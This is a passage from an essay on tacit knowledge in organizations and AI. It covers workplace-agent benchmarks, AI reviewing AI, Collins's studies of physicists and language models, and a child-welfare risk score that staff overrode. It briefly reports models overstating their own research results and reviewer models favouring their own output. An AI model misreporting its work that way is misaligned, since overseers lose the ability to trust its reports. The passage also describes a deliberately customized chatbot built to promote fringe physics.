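In ORGWorld, another 2026 benchmark, the rules don't depend on anyone's taste. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes an agent working a nine-hour day in each of 56 simulated companies. The agent has nine workplace systems, a company handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. It answers routine requests and works on projects that involve several departments, while new tasks and events arrive.

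Software counts a day as completed only if the agent finishes everything it was responsible for and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the other 16 models, 13 completed less than 20%.

This is a much harsher way of counting than Epoch's rubrics. Suppose a day has ten duties and an agent handles each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the whole day with probability

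P = p¹⁰

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has ten independent duties a day and completes the day only if it gets all ten right. An agent that got each duty right 85% of the time would complete only about 20% of its days, and a completion rate of 69.6% would require about 96% accuracy on each duty. A model with a low score may therefore do most things properly. Whether that is good enough depends on the mistakes it makes, because a forgotten reply does little harm but an unauthorized payment can do a great deal.

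The completion rates don't distinguish days when an agent left something undone from days when it broke a rule, so they don't show which rules agents broke most often. Surge AI, which built a similar test called HANDBOOK.md, gives examples of such rules. Dismissing an employee requires written authorization from one of two specific people, and an expense over $5,000 requires a manager's approval in a specific channel. These rules aren't tacit, so an agent that breaks one has failed to find it, to remember it hours later, or to notice that it applies.

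ORGWorld shows, as Epoch's test could not, that even when a company has written everything down, the best model still fails on about three days in ten. Writing out house standards is worthwhile, but it will not help much if the agent loses track of them during the day.

A high score would prove less than it seems to, because software can check only rules that somebody has already written, as the designers of these tests know. *AutoBuddy* (2026), for example, derives the expected result of each task from its simulated organization's records and governing rules. *CoworkerBench* (2026) comes closer to testing tact. In one of its tasks, a financial analyst owes the finance chief slides by 16:00, and at 09:45 somebody presses for an early answer. An agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the nine checks. The task can test the analyst's discretion only because an author decided beforehand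 which answer would be indiscreet.

Real colleagues decide some things as they go. Finance chiefs differ in whether they welcome an early "most likely yes" or resent it, and an analyst learns their preferences by working with them. ORGWorld's simulated colleagues follow scripts that its designers wrote, according to *CoworkerBench*. They can supply facts and make requests, but they can't form a new opinion about how things should be done and expect the agent to follow it. A model could therefore score 100% without having shown that it can take part in the life of a group.

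### Letting AI review AI

Companies already let models review a lot of work, including most code changes at the software company described earlier. Because models favor their own output, such review is riskier for some kinds of work than for others.

A report might have ten faults, of which six are plain mistakes, such as wrong figures and broken links, and four are failures of judgement, such as a trivial result in the headline. A reviewer that is another copy of the model that wrote the report might find five of the plain mistakes but none of the failures of judgement, because it applies the same standard for what belongs in a headline. The report would then look much more polished, but the reviewer couldn't detect four of its five remaining faults. A second review by the same model would hardly help, and a person who reads the polished version may be less suspicious than before. A model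 from another company might catch more, though models trained on similar text may make some of the same misjudgements.

The danger is greater when the model chooses between versions. If an editor simplifies a crowded chart and a model then decides which version to publish, it may restore the crowded one. The model would then be spoiling correct outputs as well as missing errors. An organization should let a model overrule a person's correction on a matter of taste only after checking, on past cases where its staff agreed which version was better, that the model usually picks that version.

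AI review works better when the reviewer can check the work against something other than its own judgment. The copies of Claude that checked Bun's new code had the old program and more than a million automated checks to rely on. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* scores agents by whether customer records, inboxes and calendars end up in the required state, rather than by a model's opinion. A reviewer can likewise recompute a report's figures or open its links. It should work from the original data, because a model's account of its own work can be misleading. The models tested in Owen and Bye's article on AI research, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", overstated their results.

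A person who knows the organization's standards therefore still has to judge whether the report makes the right point and whether the chart is fit to publish. Not every output needs this review. Epoch's basic charts now come out right most of the time, so checking every one closely would waste a designer's time. It makes more sense for the designer to check a sample and any chart that will lead a publication.

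## Physicists who ignored a fringe paper

Epoch AI had to write down much of its house standard before it could grade the models. Collins thinks some groups could not do this for their most important judgements. His best evidence comes from physicists who declined to study a paper attacking their field.

Late in 2010, a physicist at an established university sent Collins an article he had recently published in the journal *Progress in Physics*. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins gives him the pseudonym John Clapham. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space-time, and observatories such as LIGO, in the United States, look for them by sending laser light along tubes containing a vacuum. Clapham argued that this can't work, because the effect would appear only if the light travelled through a dielectric, a non-conducting material such as glass. If he was right, an international project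 costing around a billion dollars had been bound to fail from the start.

Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists and asked them to treat it as they would if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied, five of them very senior. None planned to study it further, and only two would ask anyone else about it. Poor presentation was not the main reason, and one physicist said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." Only one said he could dismiss it at once on purely technical grounds, because of calculations he had done years before. Collins points out that those calculations relied on the premises Clapham was disputing.

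The physicists were choosing how to spend their time. One had about 800 promising papers waiting in a folder. They knew they could be wrong, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so they lost nothing by ignoring this paper.

### Eight grounds for not reading on

Collins listed eight grounds for the physicists' decision to ignore the paper, based on their answers and his own knowledge of the field. The first column below gives these grounds, and the other two separate the facts behind each one from the judgement it requires.

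| Ground | What a database could supply | What depends on belonging to the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training steers physicists towards some literature and away from the rest | What physicists read and cite | Which reading habits a newcomer should learn |
| 2. Subtle aspects of style | Examples of respected and ignored papers | When a style is a reason for suspicion |
| 3. They had never heard of the journal | How often others cite it | Whether a physicist ought to know it |
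| 4. They had never heard of the author | His publications and co-authors | Whether a physicist ought to know his name |
| 5. They had never come across this article or similar ones by him | His earlier papers and who cited them | Whether their obscurity means anything |
| 6. He had achieved little in science | Where he had published | What counts as an achievement |
| 7. The same few people wrote for the journal and cited each other | The rate of self-citation | How much is too much |
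| 8. Attacks on relativity were past their "sell-by date" | Earlier attacks and the replies to them | When a question is closed |

Collins used himself to test what an outsider could do. He had studied these physicists since 1972, and he had never heard of the journal or the author either. But he didn't know enough about physics as a whole to tell whether that mattered. He could use only the last of the physicists' grounds for ignoring the paper. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and found "no obvious red flags".

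Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to this list to explain what language models lack. They think that a program could calculate a self-citation index for the seventh ground, but that nobody would know where to set the limit. (One of the physicists had pointed out to Collins that he cited himself about as often as Clapham did.) They consider the other judgements entirely tacit.

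This underrates what a model can learn from a database. Nobody has to state a limit if the model can infer one from the thousands of papers that physicists have cited or ignored. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria this way. But they object that physicists would not want statistics to replace their sense of relevance, because a new idea always looks improbable at first.

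Clapham's paper was also an easy case. Most physicists had stopped taking attacks on relativity seriously decades before, and they had written plenty explaining why. Joseph Weber's papers were much harder to judge. Weber started the search for gravitational waves with detections that his colleagues eventually rejected. They still refuted one of his later claims because it put LIGO's funding at risk, and other physicists gave another a fair hearing before rejecting it. Physicists ignored a paper he published in 1996. A model would have needed information about LIGO's budget and how much credibility Weber still had with his colleagues, and neither was in the physics in his papers.

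### From conversation to print

Collins and Thorne use such cases to make a general argument about models. When a scientific idea is new, almost nothing has been written about it. A small group of experts who trust each other argue over it, mostly in conversation, and in the process pass on the unwritten know-how needed to repeat the experiments. Most ideas die at this stage. Those that survive gain support and gradually reach the journals, until a settled account appears in textbooks and all over the internet.

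Models learn from text, so they pick up an idea late. Their answers are unreliable while experts still disagree, because the text is thin and contradictory, and become reliable once experts agree and the text is plentiful and consistent. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every one said no. People who rely on reading can do worse. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, told members of parliament to read the literature on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. That literature suggested that scientists were still arguing about the drug, though mainstream scientists hardly disagreed about giving it to pregnant women for a short time.

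Collins and Thorne use the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser that Collins studied in the 1970s, to illustrate how knowledge moves from conversation to print. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor, a heavy part about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser would fail. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied that group's odd habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. A long lead has too much inductance, meaning it resists rapid changes in current, but a scientist could build a working laser without knowing this. The reason became widely known and appeared in print only later.

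The know-how about the lead was relational, since somebody could write it down once they understood it. By then, though, laser builders were trying new things and forming new habits that nobody had explained. A company that records its experts' methods has the same problem, because it can write down any particular trick, but its record will never be complete while its staff keep inventing new ones.

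### A game show after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep publishing answers for them to absorb, or because developers correct them by hand. Their evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two holding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. The first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, so the remaining box has a 2/3 chance of holding the car, and the contestant should switch.

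In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were glass. It still recommended switching, though the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that the models had picked up online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that developers had fixed the answer. Collins then tried his own version, in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is a serious problem for their account, because the model could hardly have found that version online.

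In April 2025 they gave 20 models a new puzzle in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 advised switching to win the car. None considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one, or ask for the goat already on show. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept raised the possibility that goats were now worth more.

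The contrast is striking, but the comparison has limitations. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, including two that gave an answer without an explanation. They had also explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the respondents first, so anyone who then read about an apocalypse had good reason to suspect that it mattered. Half of the 20 models came from OpenAI and Google, and all 20 are now well over a year old.

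Collins and Thorne expect later models to solve the puzzle once people have discussed it online. That prediction can't test their theory, because a model with better reasoning would solve it too. A better test would use new, unpublished puzzles each time.

A model can follow familiar text too closely. When the writer Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later, the model answered 50%. It had apparently followed the many discussions of Schrödinger's cat, in which the cat starts out alive. An AI office assistant might similarly apply the usual procedure when one unusual fact makes it pointless.

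### Proofs that nobody had written

Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked". Two mathematical results from 2026 contradict this. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT must take exponential time. Many other results had assumed that hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A model that only repeated the prevailing published view would have ruled out such an algorithm. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved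 math's most famous problem* (2026).

Collins and Thorne accept that computers can make discoveries in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on procedures that progress takes only time and resources. Mathematics does not seem to fit this description, since mathematicians had spent more than 160 years on the Riemann hypothesis and it is hard to believe that they lacked only time. If Collins and Thorne counted every field in which AI makes a discovery as hypernormal, no discovery could count against their theory. They also accept that better design and training can improve models, which makes their claim more plausible but much weaker.

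A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A model can therefore make many attempts and find out which ones work without feedback from mathematicians. However, no program could have checked whether Clapham's paper deserved a week of the physicists' time. Mathematicians make similar judgements when they decide which theorems are important or whether a proof explains anything, and a proof checker can't make those judgements for them. The 2026 proofs show that models can go well beyond what people have written, but they don't show how well models predict what a group will consider worth its attention.

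### Choosing what the model trusts

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, examined what happens when somebody else decides which papers a model should take seriously. Two physicists picked ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, which governs the strength of electromagnetism. All twenty came from viXra, a website for work outside the mainstream. Their colleagues uploaded each set to a customized version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references leading back to viXra. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest took a few more hours.

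The physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question. On gravitational waves, the customized version scored between 0 and 2. Its answers included the claim that LIGO had detected real signals that were not ripples in space-time. Both versions' answers were fluent, and the team members who weren't physicists could not have told which was right without help.

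The customized model was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that models are unable to recognize fringe science. The ordinary version gave mainstream answers without any experience in a physics department, as Collins and Thorne would expect on settled questions.

The team also asked several models to write up an invented discovery, LIGO's detection of a system containing a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't detect a system with such a massive black hole. A specialist would have objected at once. But the mass limit for neutron stars is standard physics covered in many published sources, so the models' lack of access to physicists' conversations doesn't explain why most of them missed it. They may have just gone along with the request.

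### Upbringing and later correction

Someone has to decide which sources and conduct a model should favour. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares this with how children learn. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time, and the child learns that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are true. Collins suggests that this early sense of truth is the first building block of moral judgement, though he calls this speculation. The family also protects the child from most of the world's competing opinions until that sense is secure.

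A language model has no such childhood. It starts with text from every kind of group, including liars and cranks, and its developers correct it afterwards by training it on people's rankings of its answers and labels for offensive passages. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation. He thinks a machine might acquire a moral sense of its own if a family brought it up, but it would need to understand speech and recognize objects about as well as a child does.

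Collins's main example was ChatGPT's tendency to make things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books, but one apparently didn't exist and two were other people's books with altered titles. A referee objected that a later version no longer made this mistake. Collins replied that such a repair would be interesting only if somebody could explain how it worked.

That is a fair reply from someone who wants to understand intelligence, but an employer mainly wants to know whether the model behaves well. A different upbringing does not prove that it will behave badly. Collins's argument is more useful for showing where a model's standards of conduct come from. The people who corrected it worked for its developer and had a general public in mind. If a company's customs differ from what that public expects, the company's own staff will have to correct the model further.

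### Would recording the talk be enough?

Collins and Thorne accept that models will soon converse fluently, if they can't already. They worry that this would be dangerous, because scientists keep bad ideas out by limiting who joins the discussion, and a model that absorbed everyone's talk would lack that protection. A company could avoid some of this danger by recording only people whose judgement it trusts.

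They also say that a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, as Collins did after decades with them. The comparison may underestimate the model, which has been trained on far more physics text than Collins has read. Experiments could test whether this training makes up for the missing apprenticeship, and Collins and Thorne are keen to see them.

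Companies are already collecting data on how their employees work. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that new software would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The aim was to train AI agents to do office work. A memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

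Meta paused its employee tracking programme in June after exposing sensitive data to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). Employees had also protested, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Even without the leak, the data would have had limits, because keystrokes show how somebody fills in a form but not that everyone in the department considers the form pointless.

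Messages come closer to what Collins and Thorne have in mind, who count emails and texts between people who know each other as part of spoken conversation. Some companies sell their messages when they close. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* (2026) quotes a Forbes report that cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of messages, emails and work tickets. A model can learn from these how cielo24's staff settled their disagreements, but that group no longer exists to correct it. Access also depends partly on commercial decisions. *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, by McLaughlin and Palazzolo, reports that Slack, the workplace messaging service, has blocked other software firms from searching or storing its customers' messages even when the customers agree.

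Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge such records contain. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) proposes a company model, built partly from recorded calls, voice notes and message threads, that would learn how controllers decide what to approve and which clients get special treatment. *Hivemind* (2026) describes a system that remembers what employees tell their AI assistants, but says that such a memory holds only "residues" of tacit knowledge and can capture only the relational kind.

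*Hivemind* is probably too pessimistic about collective knowledge. The customer-support assistant picked up American manners from text, and a model with years of a team's messages could learn many of its customs. If a model with access to every conversation among gravitational-wave physicists had predicted that all ten would ignore Clapham's paper, it would have been right, and a physicist with 800 papers to read might have been glad of the prediction.

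But the physicists were doing more than predicting. Clapham's paper stayed on the fringe partly because they ignored it, and if several of them had taken it up, the question would have reopened. Their colleagues can also criticize them if they fail to recognize an Einstein. The model's prediction would not affect the paper's standing unless the physicists chose to let it. Getting access to the group's conversations is a practical problem, and it is already becoming easier. Becoming a member is harder, because it depends on whether the others correct the newcomer and take its opinion into account. A research group might one day treat a model this way, but recording more meetings won't make that happen.

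### Lowney's objection

Charles Lowney, a philosopher and one of the two reviewers Collins answered in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks Collins draws his line in the wrong place. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) recalls that Collins once argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because this takes social knowledge. Self-driving cars now do it. Collins might answer that other road users make allowances for the cars, much as a breadmaker's owner makes up for what the machine can't do. Lowney doesn't think the original argument was simply wrong, but he thinks anyone who defends human knowledge by naming tasks machines can't do will seem to keep retreating.

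Lowney prefers Polanyi's view, in which tacit knowing means combining many clues into a whole. His example is a portrait of the civil-rights campaigner Ida B. Wells made of many small photographs. Viewers see her face by looking past the individual pictures, and lose sight of it when they concentrate on one. According to Lowney, people do something similar when their bodies learn a punch and when they understand a word or a social situation. On this view, no kind of tacit knowledge is fully explicable, not even the relational and somatic kinds.

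Neural networks resemble this process because they combine many inputs into one result through layers that nobody can easily interpret. Lowney denies that they truly know anything yet, because they don't "dwell in" their clues as a living creature does. He means that nothing matters to them and that people still supply the meaning. An employer can't use this argument to tell which tasks a model will fail at.

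Lowney also argues that a model can acquire a skill that remains as unexplained as before, whereas Collins takes a machine's success at a task as a sign that people could make the know-how explicit. Once laser builders understood the need for a short lead, they could write it down in a sentence that any newcomer could use. A company that trains a model on its experts' decisions doesn't get that kind of explanation. If the experts leave and the model later goes wrong, nobody may be able to say what it should have done.

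### Whose view counts, and which rules are dead

Much of what employees learn in their first year resembles the physicists' sense of what to ignore. A meeting transcript might show five people praising a plan while the head of maintenance says she would "have to look at it", and everyone present may understand that the plan won't go ahead. A model could learn from earlier transcripts that her doubts usually stop a project. But if a new director has begun to overrule her, a model that relies on last year's records will give her doubts too much weight.

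Written rules cause a different problem. A company that uploads its handbook and tells a model to treat it as authoritative has done what the physicists' team did with the viXra papers, though with better intentions. Suppose the handbook still requires two signatures on small orders, but staff stopped getting the second one years ago with the finance director's approval. The model will hold up orders until someone signs again. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from company documents and has people approve them before agents use them. A small trial in purchasing suggested that this helps agents comply with policy, but it will help the company only if the people who approve the rules also remove obsolete ones.

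Records of what employees do can mislead a model in the opposite direction. If the logs show that staff usually skip a safety check, the rule may no longer matter, or staff may be breaking one that does. The logs look the same in both cases. The difference is whether colleagues would shrug or be alarmed if somebody mentioned the skipped checks at a meeting. A model that finds a gap between rule and practice should therefore report it to whoever is responsible for the rule. The company can then record that person's answer with a date, and the model can use it until circumstances change.

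Exceptions need more care because each one affects later cases. A model can learn how often a company has refunded customers after the deadline, and it can handle familiar cases such as a death in the family. When a customer offers a new kind of excuse, the model has no established practice to learn from. Whoever approves the refund also decides what the next customer can fairly expect, so the decision should be made by a person who will have to defend it to colleagues.

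That person also needs to belong to the group whose standard applies. Collins had spent 38 years around gravitational-wave physicists and could use only one of their eight grounds. An outside contractor who approves a company's unusual cases provides human oversight, but probably knows less about the company's customs than Collins knew about physics.

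## Child-abuse hotline workers who overruled a risk score

Since 2016, a program has given staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score for each reported family. Staff often decide against the score, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they did so more often when it was wrong.

### How the county handles a report

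Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. It can choose whether to investigate other reports, most of which concern neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). These discretionary reports made up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The county investigated 44% of the discretionary reports. An investigation can bring a family help, but it can also be traumatic and can lead a court to order the child's removal.

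A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends what to do. A supervisor makes the final decision. Before August 2016, they did this without a risk score. They could consult hundreds of items of data about a family but had little guidance on how to use them, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked at the data.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns those records into a number from 1 to 20. The first version used earlier reports to the agency, criminal history, public mental-health treatment and welfare benefits, among other records. That version combined two models, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the report. The other predicted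 whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

When the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory," but a supervisor could still dismiss the report after documenting the reasons.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made some database searches return zero when they should have found something, so a family with several earlier reports might appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

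The fault created a natural experiment. Researchers could not ethically have shown staff false scores for real children, and people may behave differently in a laboratory with invented calls. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was right.

The data covered 11,802 discretionary reports from before and after the launch. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who don't see the score, then visited these families and accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated high-risk families about as often as when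 the screen showed a mandatory investigation.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory only because of the fault. Below the highest scores, they treated families whose scores were too high much like families scored correctly.

The workers did take the tool into account. Among reports whose corrected score was in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

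These results show that the human check changed outcomes, but not that it depended on tacit knowledge. The fault affected the tool's copy of the records, and staff could still open the originals. They may have noticed some of the errors by reading the file, which a second program could also have done. The study can't separate the effects of what staff read and what they heard on the phone. It is still strong evidence for giving reviewers an independent source of information, such as the earlier images available to the radiologists.

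### What the screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The paper includes examples of what staff considered besides the risk score.

In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father's records, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff investigated because the caller had given worrying details about a visiting relative. A screener quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

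Most of this knowledge was relational, in Collins's sense. The county could add fields for who lives with or has contact with the child and what the last investigation found. In 2018 it added the type of allegation to the tool, but screeners have to choose from a fixed list, in which "Parent/Child Conflict" covers both an ordinary argument and something much worse.

Screeners also considered why someone was calling. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can raise the score. A model could learn to recognize that pattern from dates and names, but it is harder to tell whether the latest report is malicious, since an angry parent may be telling the truth. Other callers misjudge families whose customs differ from their own. One screener gave the hypothetical example of a caller horrified that a Black family swore at its children. The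 screener thought the swearing was "tacky" but that the children weren't hurt. Deciding which behaviour justifies a visit from the state takes collective knowledge, and the screener and the caller may belong to groups with different standards.

The remaining disagreement was about what the agency is for. Screeners wanted to know if the child was safe now, so they asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the child was often alone, and whether a parent was on drugs. The score predicted events over two years. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a case that scored 20, in which the child was already in custody. The screener saw no use in investigating, however accurate the prediction might be.

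Some staff thought long-term predictions should not affect their decisions. Others found them useful in principle but didn't know how to weigh them against immediate danger. Their managers wanted them to consider both, and a deputy director complained in 2018 that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation".

The county's descriptions of the score differ. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", while another county page with the same title describes it as predicting "future involvement in child welfare". These are different outcomes, because a teenager may enter foster care after refusing to go home, and a child may suffer harm that nobody reports. Foster care is still reasonable to predict, because the county records it reliably and a judge has to order the removal.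 But more data would improve only the prediction of removal. The agency's leaders have to decide how much a risk two years away should count today, and they should answer to the public for that decision.

### If a language model heard the call

A current language model could transcribe the call, compare it with the family's file and point out that the father in the records is in jail. It could also remind the screener to ask who is staying in the house. This would probably supply many of the missing facts, but it is unclear whether the model would judge callers' motives as well as an experienced screener.

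Training it to do so would be difficult. The customer-support firm had recorded how each chat ended, but Allegheny's screeners don't learn what happened to the families, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so they don't know which of the callers they distrusted were right. A model trained to copy their decisions would also copy any mistaken hunches. Training a model to predict foster care would give it more information to learn from, but the goal would still be disputed.

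The county could start with the reports that it must investigate by law. It could have a model and a screener each predict from the call whether the allegation was true, then compare their predictions with the investigators' findings. Since the county investigates all these reports, no outcomes would be missing because of screening decisions. The results might not apply to neglect, but they would show whether hearing the call helps.

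### Two comparisons of racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
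|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Following the rule would also have meant investigating more children overall, about 59% compared with 47%, so the two gaps aren't fully comparable. But in the original analysis, staff decisions produced a smaller gap than the rule at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 to 20.

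Staff often discounted high scores that they blamed on a family's long history with public services, and Black families tend to have more such history. Most staff were not trying to narrow the gap, but some deliberately allowed for bias among the people who make reports.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the tool by comparing decisions before and after its introduction. Beforehand, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6 points, for reports with the highest scores, where the default was to investigate. Two of the three researchers helped to design the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

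Both conclusions can be true, because Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff who had no tool. The gap may be smallest when staff and tool work together. How much the tool contributed is less certain, because Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 points afterward. They counted children instead of reports and covered fewer years.

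A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions were better, since one group of children may be in greater danger than another. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer apparent mistakes after workers began using the tool. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 25% to 20% of discretionary reports involving Black children, and from 22% to 18% of those involving white children. Cases in which a report was dismissed but the child was removed from home within six months also became rarer for both groups.

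### Why nobody can say who was more accurate

Cheng and colleagues first calculated that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score would have been right for 48.4% and staff were right for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

Cleaner data can't fully solve this problem, because the decision affects the outcome. Suppose staff dismissed a report that the rule would have sent for investigation. The child is then less likely to enter foster care, partly because no investigator visits. As one screener said of removals, "we're the only ones that can remove the children". If the child stays at home and nobody makes another report soon, the rule counts as wrong, even though an investigator might have found serious danger. Without a reliable right answer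 for each case, nobody can count how many errors staff corrected and how many they added.

A field experiment avoided part of the problem by using an outcome that the agency doesn't decide. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly gave child-protection workers access to a risk score. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell when workers had it. This is good evidence that a score can help people decide, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agency relied on the score alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the results suggest that the score let workers concentrate on other important parts of the allegation.

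Staff don't always use a score this much. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. Allegheny's staff gave similar reasons, often with good evidence. But every score lacks some context, so a worker can use that objection to dismiss even a correct score.

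### How overrides can go wrong

Allegheny's staff sometimes misunderstood the score they were overruling. The county told them little about how it worked, partly to stop them from manipulating it, so they formed their own theories and bet on what the next score would be. Many of their guesses were right, but some workers believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, when more children lowered it. A supervisor who dismisses a high score as the result of a big family could be ignoring a real warning.

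Pressure from above can cause the opposite mistake. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations, and some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they had followed scores they thought were wrong. One supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff who sent comments about a score often got back an explanation of why it was right, and some stopped commenting. Reviewing overrides is sensible, since some will be careless, but the county would learn more if it also reviewed cases where staff agreed with the score, and judged both on the evidence available at the time.

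### The tool and its users since then

The faulty scores and Cheng and colleagues' figures come from the tool's first version. In November 2018 the county stopped predicting repeat reports, which the designers had found to be a poor measure of risk, and stopped using welfare benefits to calculate the score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the latest version dates from 2019. In October 2026 the county still said on its website that it used the tool to support professional judgement, not to replace it.

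The staff have also changed since the faulty scores of 2016 and 2017. The workers who dealt with those scores had learned to screen reports without one, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners said they had done the job without the tool, four had not, and one was unsure.

Screeners still assessed a report before they ran the tool, which gave new screeners some practice in forming their own view. But they could spend years learning to predict the score and not know when to doubt it. To help prevent this, the county could hide the score in some training cases and tell screeners what investigators later found.

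## Doctors who signed insurance denials in seconds

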